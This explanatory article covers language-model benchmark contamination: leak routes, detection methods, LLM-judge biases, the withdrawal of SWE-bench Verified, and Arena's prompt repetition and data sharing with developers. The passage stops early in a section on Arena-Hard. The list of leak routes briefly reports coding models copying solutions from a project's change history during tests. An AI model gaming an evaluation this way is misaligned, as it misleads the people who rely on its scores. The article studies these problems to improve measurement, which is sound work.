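# Building language model benchmarks from real user queries to limit training-data contamination

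## How test questions leak into training, and why real queries might help

A language model benchmark is a set of questions or tasks and a way to score the answers. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, companies use them to choose products, and researchers use them to track progress. Most well-known benchmarks are static, meaning their questions stay the same after publication, and anyone can download them. This keeps scores comparable between laboratories and between years, but it also puts the questions, and often the answers, on the web, where developers gather training data. Contamination occurs when a test's questions, answers or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. The model's score then reflects both general ability and familiarity with the test, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside.

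One response is to build tests from real user queries, meaning requests that people made for their own purposes or out of curiosity to a chatbot, search engine, coding agent or question-and-answer site. People make new requests every day, so developers can keep replacing the test's questions, making it a live benchmark. Whether this prevents contamination depends on how test material reaches a model.

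### Five routes

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Later stages use smaller, more selective data. They can include fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, where it is rewarded when its answer to a task passes a check. The data from all these stages includes little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff.

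Test questions can enter the training data at any stage of training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's published training data and found reworded test problems in the pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data. They also found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, word for word in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

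Test material can help a model by five routes:

1. The question was in the training data, as with the ZebraLogic puzzles.
2. The answer was in the training data. The repair for a bug in Django, a web framework, sits in Django's public code, where a model can learn it without ever meeting the test.
3. A paraphrase was in the training data. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's pretraining data include a differently worded function that does exactly that.
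4. The developer received the prompt during earlier testing. In 2022 and 2023 researchers pasted benchmark questions into ChatGPT's website, under terms that let OpenAI train on them.
5. The model finds the answer while taking the test. Some coding models copied solutions from a project's record of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

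Looking up the answer during the test is search-time leakage, and it can happen to a model whose training data are spotless.

How much paraphrases matter is not well settled. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models, of up to 344 million parameters, on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline with ten copies or fewer and jumped to the ceiling at around a hundred. But the whole gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, because these models had memorised strings of text.

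Spiesberger and colleagues got a different result with models of seven to nine billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded items from one half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models fine-tuned on clean data. This is a case of distribution overfitting, in which training on similar prompts raises a model's score on test items it hasn't seen but doesn't improve its performance on other tasks. The evidence that the gain didn't carry over is thin, though, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the comparison test and one of the other two models improved on it slightly. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles also barely helped. Still, the larger models are a better guide to current systems than the tiny ones, and it would be unwise to treat paraphrased test items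 as harmless.

Researchers can leak test questions to a developer by entering them into its model, which is easy to overlook because nothing is published. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the first year after ChatGPT's release. In 90 of them, researchers used the public website instead of the programming interface (API), and so gave OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. OpenAI's policy excluded API data from training, but what it did with these samples is unknown.

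A held-out set, meaning test questions kept out of public releases and training data, makes this kind of leak less likely but doesn't rule it out. Testing a commercial model means sending it the questions, and *TRUCE* (2024) points out that the tester must then trust the model's owner not to train on them. Many providers let customers turn off prompt storage, but *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that keeping the set secret then also depends on every researcher who handles it using those controls correctly every time.

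### Looking for copies

The simplest check for contamination is n-gram overlap. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the word-pieces that a model processes), and the check flags a test question when enough of its n-grams also occur in the training text. OpenAI looked for shared 13-grams when it built GPT-3, and for shared 50-character strings with GPT-4. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) used web search results in place of training data, which was not available to search. It flagged a question if more than 30% of its 8-grams appeared in the results and the correct answer did too. Requiring the answer excludes pages that merely cover the same topic.

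Searching for overlapping text finds verbatim copies with little computation but misses nearly everything else. Rewording a problem removes the shared runs of text, though anyone who has solved one version can solve the other. Spiesberger and colleagues applied developers' publicly described filters to pairs of texts they had already identified as the same problem in different words. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% for CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and 0.6% for MBPP. Looser matching catches some of the copies that exact matching misses. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a tool for approximate text search, lists 36 benchmark items that only the approximate search flagged.

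Comparing text embeddings can catch a paraphrase that shares no phrase with the original. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, so similar texts have similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction. However, texts on the same subject can score highly even when they pose different problems. In the Olmo 3 data, between 60% and 85% of the sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates, and the rate fell towards zero among less similar pairs, so no threshold separates duplicates from non-duplicates cleanly. Checking only the nearest neighbour also misses many duplicates. The nearest neighbour was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, but 75.9% of them had a duplicate somewhere in the top hundred matches from each training dataset.

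The difference between similar and identical problems matters for scores. When the same researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the closest texts that were not duplicates, its test scores did not improve, and on ZebraLogic they fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. An embedding search therefore finds only possible duplicates, and a person or model still has to read the pairs to confirm them.

Both methods also need the training data, which most commercial developers keep private. Outsiders can instead prompt a model to recite a test item, but a model can benefit from a leaked item without being able to recite it. Balloccu and colleagues distrust negative results from this test because some products filter out text that closely matches their training data, and because recitation reveals only the most extreme memorisation.

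### Grading without an answer key

Another defence is to ask questions that have no single correct answer to leak. Most real user queries are like this. For example, if a user asks for help softening an email to a landlord, people can reasonably disagree about which of two replies is better. Human graders are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers or picks the better of two. A benchmark may also give the judge a rubric, a list of specific criteria for grading one answer.

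Language models used as judges have their own biases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defined three that researchers have studied since: position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears; verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers even when they are no better; and self-enhancement bias, a preference for the judge's own answers. All the judges tested in that paper showed strong position bias, but there was too little data to determine whether they favoured their own answers.

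Judges' biases have since changed. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers for which the fair verdict was a tie, and scored each bias as the share of verdicts for one side minus the share for the other. Position bias had almost disappeared, at 0.04 or less. Llama 3.3 favoured longer answers (+0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones (−0.12). The largest bias, which had received little attention, was towards answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. It ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, so readability explains only a little of this bias.

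Position bias may persist in some judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still finds it, to widely varying degrees, in judges that handle images as well as text. It also finds that judges rate their own answers higher, which is a concern when the ranking includes models from the judge's own family.

A common way to fix some of this is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik combined this with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, and the best judge then matched human preferences on 71% of comparisons, which still leaves considerable room for error. Replacing an answer key with a judge therefore removes one source of distortion but adds another.

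### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a test has 500 questions, and a model answers 60% of them correctly when they are new to it and 95% when they have leaked. If a share $\lambda$ of the questions leaked, the expected score is

$$S = (1-\lambda)\times 0.60 + \lambda \times 0.95 .$$

With $\lambda = 0.10$, this gives $0.54 + 0.095 = 0.635$, or 63.5%, so the 50 leaked questions raise the score by 3.5 points. The standard error of a 60% score on 500 questions, meaning the typical error from having drawn these particular questions, is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 500}$, or about 2.2 points. The gain from the leak is larger than this, but not by enough for anyone to notice it in a single result.

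Leaked test questions can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model's true score on a 500-question test is 60%, but 10% of the questions leaked into its training data and it answers 95% of those correctly. Its published score is then 63.5%, which is 1.5 points above that of a rival whose true score is 62% and whose training data contain none of the test. The order flips once the leaked share passes $2/35$, or about 5.7%, which is 29 questions out of 500. If the same 10% had leaked to both models, and both answered 95% of those questions correctly, the rival would still lead, by 1.8 points instead of 2. *Unequal* exposure therefore corrupts the ranking, and two developers with different data and different filters have little reason to end up equally exposed.

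Adding questions doesn't solve this. On a test of 5,000 questions, the standard error drops to 0.7 points, but if a tenth of the questions leaked, the score is still inflated by 3.5 points, which now looks like a highly significant improvement.

In the formula, the score rises in a straight line with the leaked share. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports roughly that pattern for models fine-tuned to spot security flaws in code, after adding 20%, 40% and so on up to 100% of the test set to their training data. The 95% figure is more doubtful, because a model may still get an item wrong after training on it, and how much exposure helps has to be measured.

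### LeakScale

It is hard to tell from existing benchmarks whether leaked questions raise a model's score. A model may do better on questions that appear on the web because popular questions are easier. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) addressed this by building tasks whose answers nobody could work out and controlling which models were given the answers.

Each task is a database query or a short Python function with one value missing. The model receives a meaningless key and four candidate values. A private table matches the key to the correct value, and the task contains no clues to the match. A program inserts the model's choice and runs the finished code on hidden data. Before testing any model, Singh ran all four candidates and kept a task only if one candidate passed every check and the other three each failed at least a quarter of them.

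Singh then split the 2,048 tasks into halves. For each combination of model and programming domain, Singh trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model without changing the original, one on the answers to each half. Each answer appeared 32 times in each of two formats. Every task therefore has one result from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that wasn't, and the estimate is the average difference between them. Differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out because each comparison uses two results on the same task.

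| Model and domain | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 |

All four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The effect was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after renaming the tables, columns or data fields. This is evidence against the idea that rewording a leaked question makes it safe to use again.

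These numbers should not be applied to ordinary benchmarks. Accuracy without exposure is 25% by design because the model has no information and must guess among four options, whereas on a normal test it can often reason its way to the answer. The exposure also came through fine-tuning, not from stray copies among trillions of words of web text. Singh ran the adapters at a reduced scale, between 0.28 and 0.44, and the effects would presumably differ at another setting. The experiment does establish that exposure by itself raises scores, by amounts that vary threefold between models and domains. It also suggests that the 95% in the worked example is a severe case. If exposure raised accuracy on a tenth of a benchmark's items by the amounts in the table, the total score would rise by only 0.3 to 1.1 points.

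### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known benchmark compromised by contamination so far, SWE-bench (2023), was built from real requests. Its tasks come from GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report bugs. Each task pairs a bug report or feature request from one of 12 Python projects with the project's code from before the fix. A model has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented a subset of 500 tasks, chosen after human engineers had checked 1,699, with three reviewing each one. Scores on this subset became standard in announcements of new models.

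OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, after the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details missing from the description. One task, for instance, could be passed only by creating a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

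The evidence of contamination came from several directions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then set GPT-5 to question three models over up to 15 turns per task, looking for signs that they knew the material. All three did, for certain tasks:

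- GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a snippet of the task description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed file word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both the task and the fix when given only the task's identification number.

GPT-5 had the correct fixes while it asked, which could have contaminated the experiment. Another model therefore checked, in the strongest cases, that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

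This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It is weaker evidence of how much this raised their scores, which OpenAI does not estimate. But the flawed tests make the exposure matter more. If a test requires a function name that the description omits, a model that remembers the original fix will pass where an able programmer would fail. The top models have solved most of the sound tasks, so their ranking depends on the flawed ones.

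As a replacement, OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which draws longer tasks from the history of software projects and on which its probes had found rarer and milder contamination. Later in 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and retracted the recommendation. The tasks came from reports and code that people wrote for each other, often over a long discussion, and the pieces do not always add up to a task that makes sense in isolation. The same problem could affect any test made from real requests. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail that includes leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

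### Real, recent and unpublished

Every task in SWE-bench Verified began with somebody who wanted a problem fixed. This did not keep the tasks out of training data, because resolved GitHub issues are posted publicly with their solutions. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) had warned against this kind of material. People who recommend real queries as a cure for contamination tend to treat three distinct properties as one.

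Whether a query is real depends on who asked it and why. Using real queries makes a test more representative of what people want from a model, but it does not by itself block any of the five routes by which test questions leak into training.

Whether a question is new depends on the model. A question written in June is new to a model with a training cutoff in March but may be old to its successor, so a benchmark that relies on recent questions needs a steady supply of them. Real queries can provide that supply. Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote, collects new prompts as a by-product of people using it. But a recent prompt can still be a near-duplicate, meaning that it asks almost the same thing as an earlier one. If someone asks today how to flatten a nested list in Python, the answer has been online for years. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be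 Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with constantly replacing questions, which is that the benchmark becomes a shifting target. It is hard to tell whether this year's model beats last year's when the two were tested on different questions.

A question is unpublished if its text has never appeared where a developer's web crawler could collect it. Keeping a question unpublished keeps it out of scraped data, however old it is, but also prevents outsiders from checking the results. A model may still have learned the answer elsewhere, or may look it up during the test. A prompt that someone typed into a company's chatbot this morning may be real, recent and unpublished, but the company already has it. Whether the company will train on it depends on the company's terms of service and the user's settings, and benchmark creators can rarely verify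 either.

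## Arena: a continuous stream of new prompts

Arena tests models on whatever its visitors type, rather than on a fixed list of questions. Researchers at LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, launched the site in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. By June 2026, according to Arena, more than 10 million people were using it each month, and visitors had contributed over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes.

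Arena's large supply of new prompts may not be enough to prevent contamination. The site has to send every prompt to models it ranks, and many of those models run on their developers' own servers.

### Battles, votes and scores

A battle begins when a visitor types a prompt. Arena picks two models, sends the prompt to both and displays their replies side by side, labelled only A and B. Visitors can send follow-up messages before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Arena then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the models were still anonymous, so a model can't win on its reputation.

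A simple tally of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. It gives each competitor $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}} .$$

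The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena then converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings:

$$R_i = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta_i .$$

Suppose A wins 64 of its 100 battles with B, B wins 64 of its 100 battles with C, and nobody votes for a tie. Odds of 64 to 36 are about 1.78 to 1. The natural logarithm of 1.78 is about 0.575, and multiplying it by $400/\ln 10$, or about 173.7, gives a gap of 100 points in each pair. If C's score is 1,000, then B's is 1,100 and A's is 1,200. A and C have had no battles with each other, but multiplying the odds for the two pairs gives about 3.16 to 1, so the method predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

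Small gaps between Arena scores mean little. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) puts the standard error of a score at about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes between evenly matched models, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. At that number of votes, a ten-point lead, which corresponds to winning 51.4% of battles, could easily be noise.

The method also assumes that each model has a single strength, regardless of its opponent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that this assumption fails for related models. Results depart from it most between versions of the same model, less between different sizes, and less still between models that share only a laboratory. Unrelated models that joined Arena at about the same time fit the assumption well.

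Changes in the prompts cause a different problem, because once Arena stops giving a model battles, its score depends on the prompts people were sending at the time. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe this shifting-target problem, and a steady flow of prompts makes it worse. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, four models competed while the prompts shifted from one type of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking of all four. On the real site, they found that 205 of 243 public models had played ten or fewer battles on average over seven weeks in early 2025, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

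Bradley-Terry lets Arena add terms for things other than a model's strength, and Arena already uses this to adjust for style, such as an answer's length and formatting. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its direct chats, where the visitor has chosen a model, into battles. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder than the usual ones, and more of them involve coding. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the votes were biased towards the reply on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias and started counting the votes in May.

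### How often people ask the same thing

Arena scores a model on prompts that visitors send after its training has ended, whereas developers can train on every question in a static test beforehand. Arena also has no answer key to leak, because visitors decide which reply is better. But a prompt that arrives today may repeat one from last month, and a developer may have trained on the earlier copy, so LMArena went too far when it wrote in June 2025 that models "can't memorize a test".

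Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* measured how many prompts were new in 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. The researchers turned each prompt into a text embedding and found the most similar earlier prompt, counting the two as duplicates if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. They chose this threshold by reading pairs of prompts and judging when both made the same request. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate from any previous day. This share was higher at first, when there were few earlier prompts to compare with, and then settled between 70% and 80%.

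The repeats had three main sources:

- Some form of "hi", in various languages, made up 2.1% of the data.
- Visitors often sent a prompt, voted, and then sent it again to a new pair of models.
- Some people used well-known trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8.

The trick questions became more common when a new model came out. Freshness fell sharply in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and many visitors asked about strawberries. This timing is bad for a benchmark because a new model faces the most predictable prompts when people are paying the most attention to its score.

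When the study also counted matches from earlier on the same day, 65% of prompts were new. Leaving out a user's own repeats from that day raised this to 80%. (The study also describes 65% as the share of prompts that people had already sent, but its other figures only make sense if 65% were new.) Repeats by one person are fairly harmless here because the same question goes to several pairs of models within minutes, which is too fast for anyone to train on it.

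Arena also compared the prompts with popular benchmarks and found matches for under 1%, so a model gains little on Arena from having memorised those benchmarks. The comparison doesn't rule out that Arena's own prompts are in training data. The study also didn't search the wider web, so a prompt that is new to Arena could still be an old exam question.

Singh and colleagues measured repetition with different data. Many of them worked at Cohere, which had several models on the leaderboard and had kept the prompts that Arena sent to them. They analysed 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, leaving out February, which had too little data. Removing duplicates reduced each month's prompts by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% when near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.95)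 were included.

| | Arena | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to December 2024 | November 2024 to April 2025 |
| Data | 355,575 battles | 197,217 single-turn conversations with Cohere's models |
| Embedding model | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Cohere's embed-multilingual-v3.0 |
| Threshold for a near-duplicate | 0.7 or more | Above 0.95 |
| Time window | Each day against all previous days | Within a month, and one month against another |
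| Main result | About 25% had an earlier match | 20.14% were duplicates within a month; 9% of December's prompts recurred in January |

The 25% and the 20% are close mostly by coincidence. With the same embedding model, a threshold of 0.7 would catch far more pairs than one of 0.95. But the embedding models were different, and two models can give the same pair of prompts quite different similarities, so nobody can convert one threshold into the other. A loose threshold may also count prompts that share only a topic, as happened when Spiesberger and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 data.

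The time windows differ too. Arena's 25% excludes repeats from the same day, while the 20% includes them. The 9% is the share of December's prompts that came back in January, whereas Arena's figure is based on comparing each new prompt with all earlier prompts in the sample. As the sample's history grows, each new prompt has more chances to match an earlier one.

Cohere also saw only part of the traffic, so its figure for repetition between months is probably too low. If one visitor asks a question in December and another asks it once in January, and Cohere's models take part in a tenth of January's battles, Cohere has only a one-in-ten chance of seeing the second copy. The strawberry question comes up so often that Cohere would see it repeated anyway, but it would miss most of the rarer repeats.

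Newer figures are scarce. In June 2025 LMArena said that around 70% of each month's prompts were fresh, but it did not explain its method. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) sorted the prompts in an LMArena dataset by topic and found over 1,000 that were only a greeting, along with groups of highly repetitive prompts, but it did not calculate how often prompts repeat. Both detailed studies predate most of Arena's growth, so the current level of repetition could be higher or lower.

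Most of Arena's prompts are new, but either estimate leaves enough repetition to affect a ranking. Suppose a fifth of a model's battles use repeated prompts, and training on them raises its win rate in those battles from 50% to 60%. Its overall win rate rises to 52%, which adds 14 points to its score, more than twice the standard error after 3,000 votes. The 60% is illustrative, and Arena removes some duplicates, including the greetings, from its ranking.

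### Developers receive the prompts

Cohere could study repeated prompts because it had received them. When Arena runs a battle, it sends the visitor's prompt to each model, often through the API of the company that made it. A company that runs its own model therefore receives the full text of every prompt sent to it, but not the visitor's vote. In the period that Singh and colleagues studied, developers could also request 20% of the data on their own models, including the votes, and Cohere obtained 43,729 battles that way. If another firm hosted a developer's model, the developer had to rely on such requests or on Arena's public datasets.

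Arena shares data with AI developers by design, whereas researchers who pasted benchmark items into ChatGPT leaked them by accident. According to Arena's FAQ, the site may share visitors' conversations with companies working to improve AI.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the prompts from the number of battles its models had played. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. A group of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training data or code may be private, received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. These shares count each battle twice, once for each model, so a company with a fifth of the total could have seen the prompts from two-fifths of all battles if its models never faced each other.

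In a published reply, Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, and that the paper's much smaller figure for open-source models left out open-weight ones such as Llama and Gemma. The paper's figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the numbers. They disagree about whether Llama, which Meta releases for download, belongs with commercial models or with those from universities and non-profits. This classification matters less for contamination than who runs the servers.

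The paper also criticizes Arena for showing some companies' models far more often than others. In the sample, one OpenAI model appeared in 34% of battles on its peak day, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. The OpenAI figure comes from only 100 battles on one day in February 2025, just after GPT-4.5 came out, so it is weak evidence about a normal day. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This policy is reasonable for a website, but it gives the developers of leading models more prompts than anyone else.

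It isn't publicly known whether companies train on these prompts. Singh and colleagues think it likely, given how much a high rank is worth, but they have no direct evidence. A company could also benefit without training on the prompts themselves, by using their mix of topics to decide how much coding or mathematics to include in its training data, or by writing new prompts that resemble them.

### What Arena data does for a model

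To estimate how much such data could help, the same researchers fine-tuned three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples. None of the first version's examples came from Arena battles, compared with 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding data.

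The researchers then tested the three models on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts selected from Arena. They used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to check general ability.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
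| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score stayed about the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefits are specific to Arena. They consider the estimate conservative because they didn't tune the training and some companies have several times as much data.

Arena disputed that this represents a 112% gain on Arena itself. It pointed out that Arena-Hard is a static benchmark with 500 prompts and a language model as the judge, whereas Arena uses fresh prompts and human voters. This is a fair objection to any headline about Arena scores. Raising a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale. A little more chat data is unlikely to produce a gain near that size in a commercial model already trained extensively on conversations.

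The experiment shows that training on past Arena battles improves a model's answers to other prompts from Arena's users, at least as judged by GPT-4o. Some of the gain may come from style, since the training examples could have taught the model to write in a way that GPT-4o rates highly. Some may come from ordinary contamination, because Arena-Hard's prompts also came from Arena and may have had near-duplicates in the training data. The gain might be smaller or larger with new prompts and human voters, but nobody outside the companies has published that comparison.

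MMLU is also a weak check on whether the gain carries over. Chat data teaches a model how to answer open-ended requests, and there is no particular reason for it to improve scores on multiple-choice questions. A better comparison would have used open-ended requests from people who don't visit Arena. If the model had improved on those too, the explanation would have been good training data rather than distribution overfitting. The results fit distribution overfitting, but they can't rule out that the Arena data was simply good training data.

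Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, distinguishes training on the test set, which is plainly a problem, from training on the test task, which may be a legitimate way to improve a model. If people on Arena prefer a certain kind of answer, a developer who learns to provide it has arguably made a better product. The competition is unfair because some developers have much more Arena data to train on than others. Dominguez-Olmedo therefore wants Arena to release all its data so that everyone can train on it.

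Arena releases only part of its data, such as the 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) published that July. Releasing all of it would make exposure more equal, which matters because unequal exposure is what reverses rankings. But it would also give every developer the recurring prompts, and you still couldn't tell from a high score whether a model is better for people who don't use Arena. Full release would also put many more visitors' conversations on the web, and removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous.

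### Testing variants in private

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh and colleagues asked anonymous models who had made them and identified 27 that Meta tested in early 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. A developer could test many variants and publish only the best one's score. Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine that year.

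Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. The paper's approximation gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it overestimates the gain. With the paper's standard error of 6.3 points, the exact expected gain is about 14 points, which is close to Arena's estimate. This comparison assumes that the variants are equally good.

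Arena and the researchers disagree about variants that differ in quality. In the paper's simulations, the gain from picking the best of 20 such variants was around 50 points. Arena objected that this number depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. Arena is right that picking a better model isn't a measurement error. But "better" here means preferred by Arena's voters, and a company that can try 27 versions has more chances to find one they prefer.

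Private tests also let companies collect prompts. When Cohere increased its variants on the site from one to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena didn't address this in its reply, although it matters more for contamination than a few points gained by luck.

Arena has since changed its rules for scores but continues to share data. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026, developers can still test several variants anonymously. If a developer releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. In 2025 Arena had proposed this label only for developers that tested more than ten variants at once, with a requirement of 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every model that was tested anonymously, but the policy doesn't include the number of votes required.

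New votes reduce the inflation from picking a lucky score, but not any inflation from prompts the developer already has. The same policy states that Arena removes personal and sensitive information from conversations in tests of unreleased models, then shares the data with the models' developers to help them improve those models. Arena has a commercial reason to keep developers happy, since AI laboratories are among the customers for its paid evaluations. Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports that its business offering reached annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026.

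### Who asks, and which prompts count as expert

Arena's prompts reflect the interests of people who choose to spend time comparing chatbots. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, about 30% of the prompts were about programming and software development. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of 33,000 earlier conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The prompts are more varied in language. LMArena found over 100 languages in its data from mid-2025, though slightly more than half of the prompts were in English.

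These are real user queries, but much of the curiosity behind them is about the models. Someone who asks how many r's are in "strawberry" already knows the answer and wants to see whether the model does. Such prompts are also the easiest to prepare for, because they circulate on social media with their answers. The direct chats that Arena has been converting into battles since March 2026 may be closer to everyday use, since the visitor was already in the middle of a conversation.

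The mix of prompts also changes. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Recent prompts are therefore more useful to developers than old ones, and developers who receive prompts continuously through their own APIs have an advantage over those who wait for a public release.

In November 2025, Arena introduced a stricter filter called Arena Expert, which selects prompts that are specific and require deep reasoning. According to the changelog, it keeps 5.5% of prompts, while the older Hard category keeps about a third. The filter assesses the prompt rather than the user, so an "expert" prompt needn't come from someone with qualifications in the subject.

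The selection of prompts makes a large difference to some models' scores. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared general and expert scores for 139 models in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were practically tied on general prompts, with 1460 and 1465 points, but scored 1545 and 1440 on expert prompts. That 105-point gap means Claude should win about 65% of their battles on expert prompts. Models that reason at length before answering scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while other models scored 9 points lower.

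Greetings and one-line riddles are unlikely to pass a filter for depth and specificity, so expert prompts are presumably repeated less often than other prompts. Neither study of repeated prompts covers them, because both predate the filter. Scores based only on expert prompts are less precise. If a model has 3,000 votes and 5.5% of them are on expert prompts, its expert score rests on 165 votes and has a standard error of about 27 points, compared with 6 for all 3,000. The filter only decides which votes count towards the expert ranking, after Arena has already sent the prompts to the models.

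## Arena-Hard: selecting difficult prompts automatically

Arena needs thousands of votes to score a model precisely, and collecting them is too slow for a developer who wants to compare this week's version of a model with last week's. In April 2024, Arena's researchers released Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that visitors had typed into Arena. An LLM judge replaces the voters, and testing one model costs about $20.

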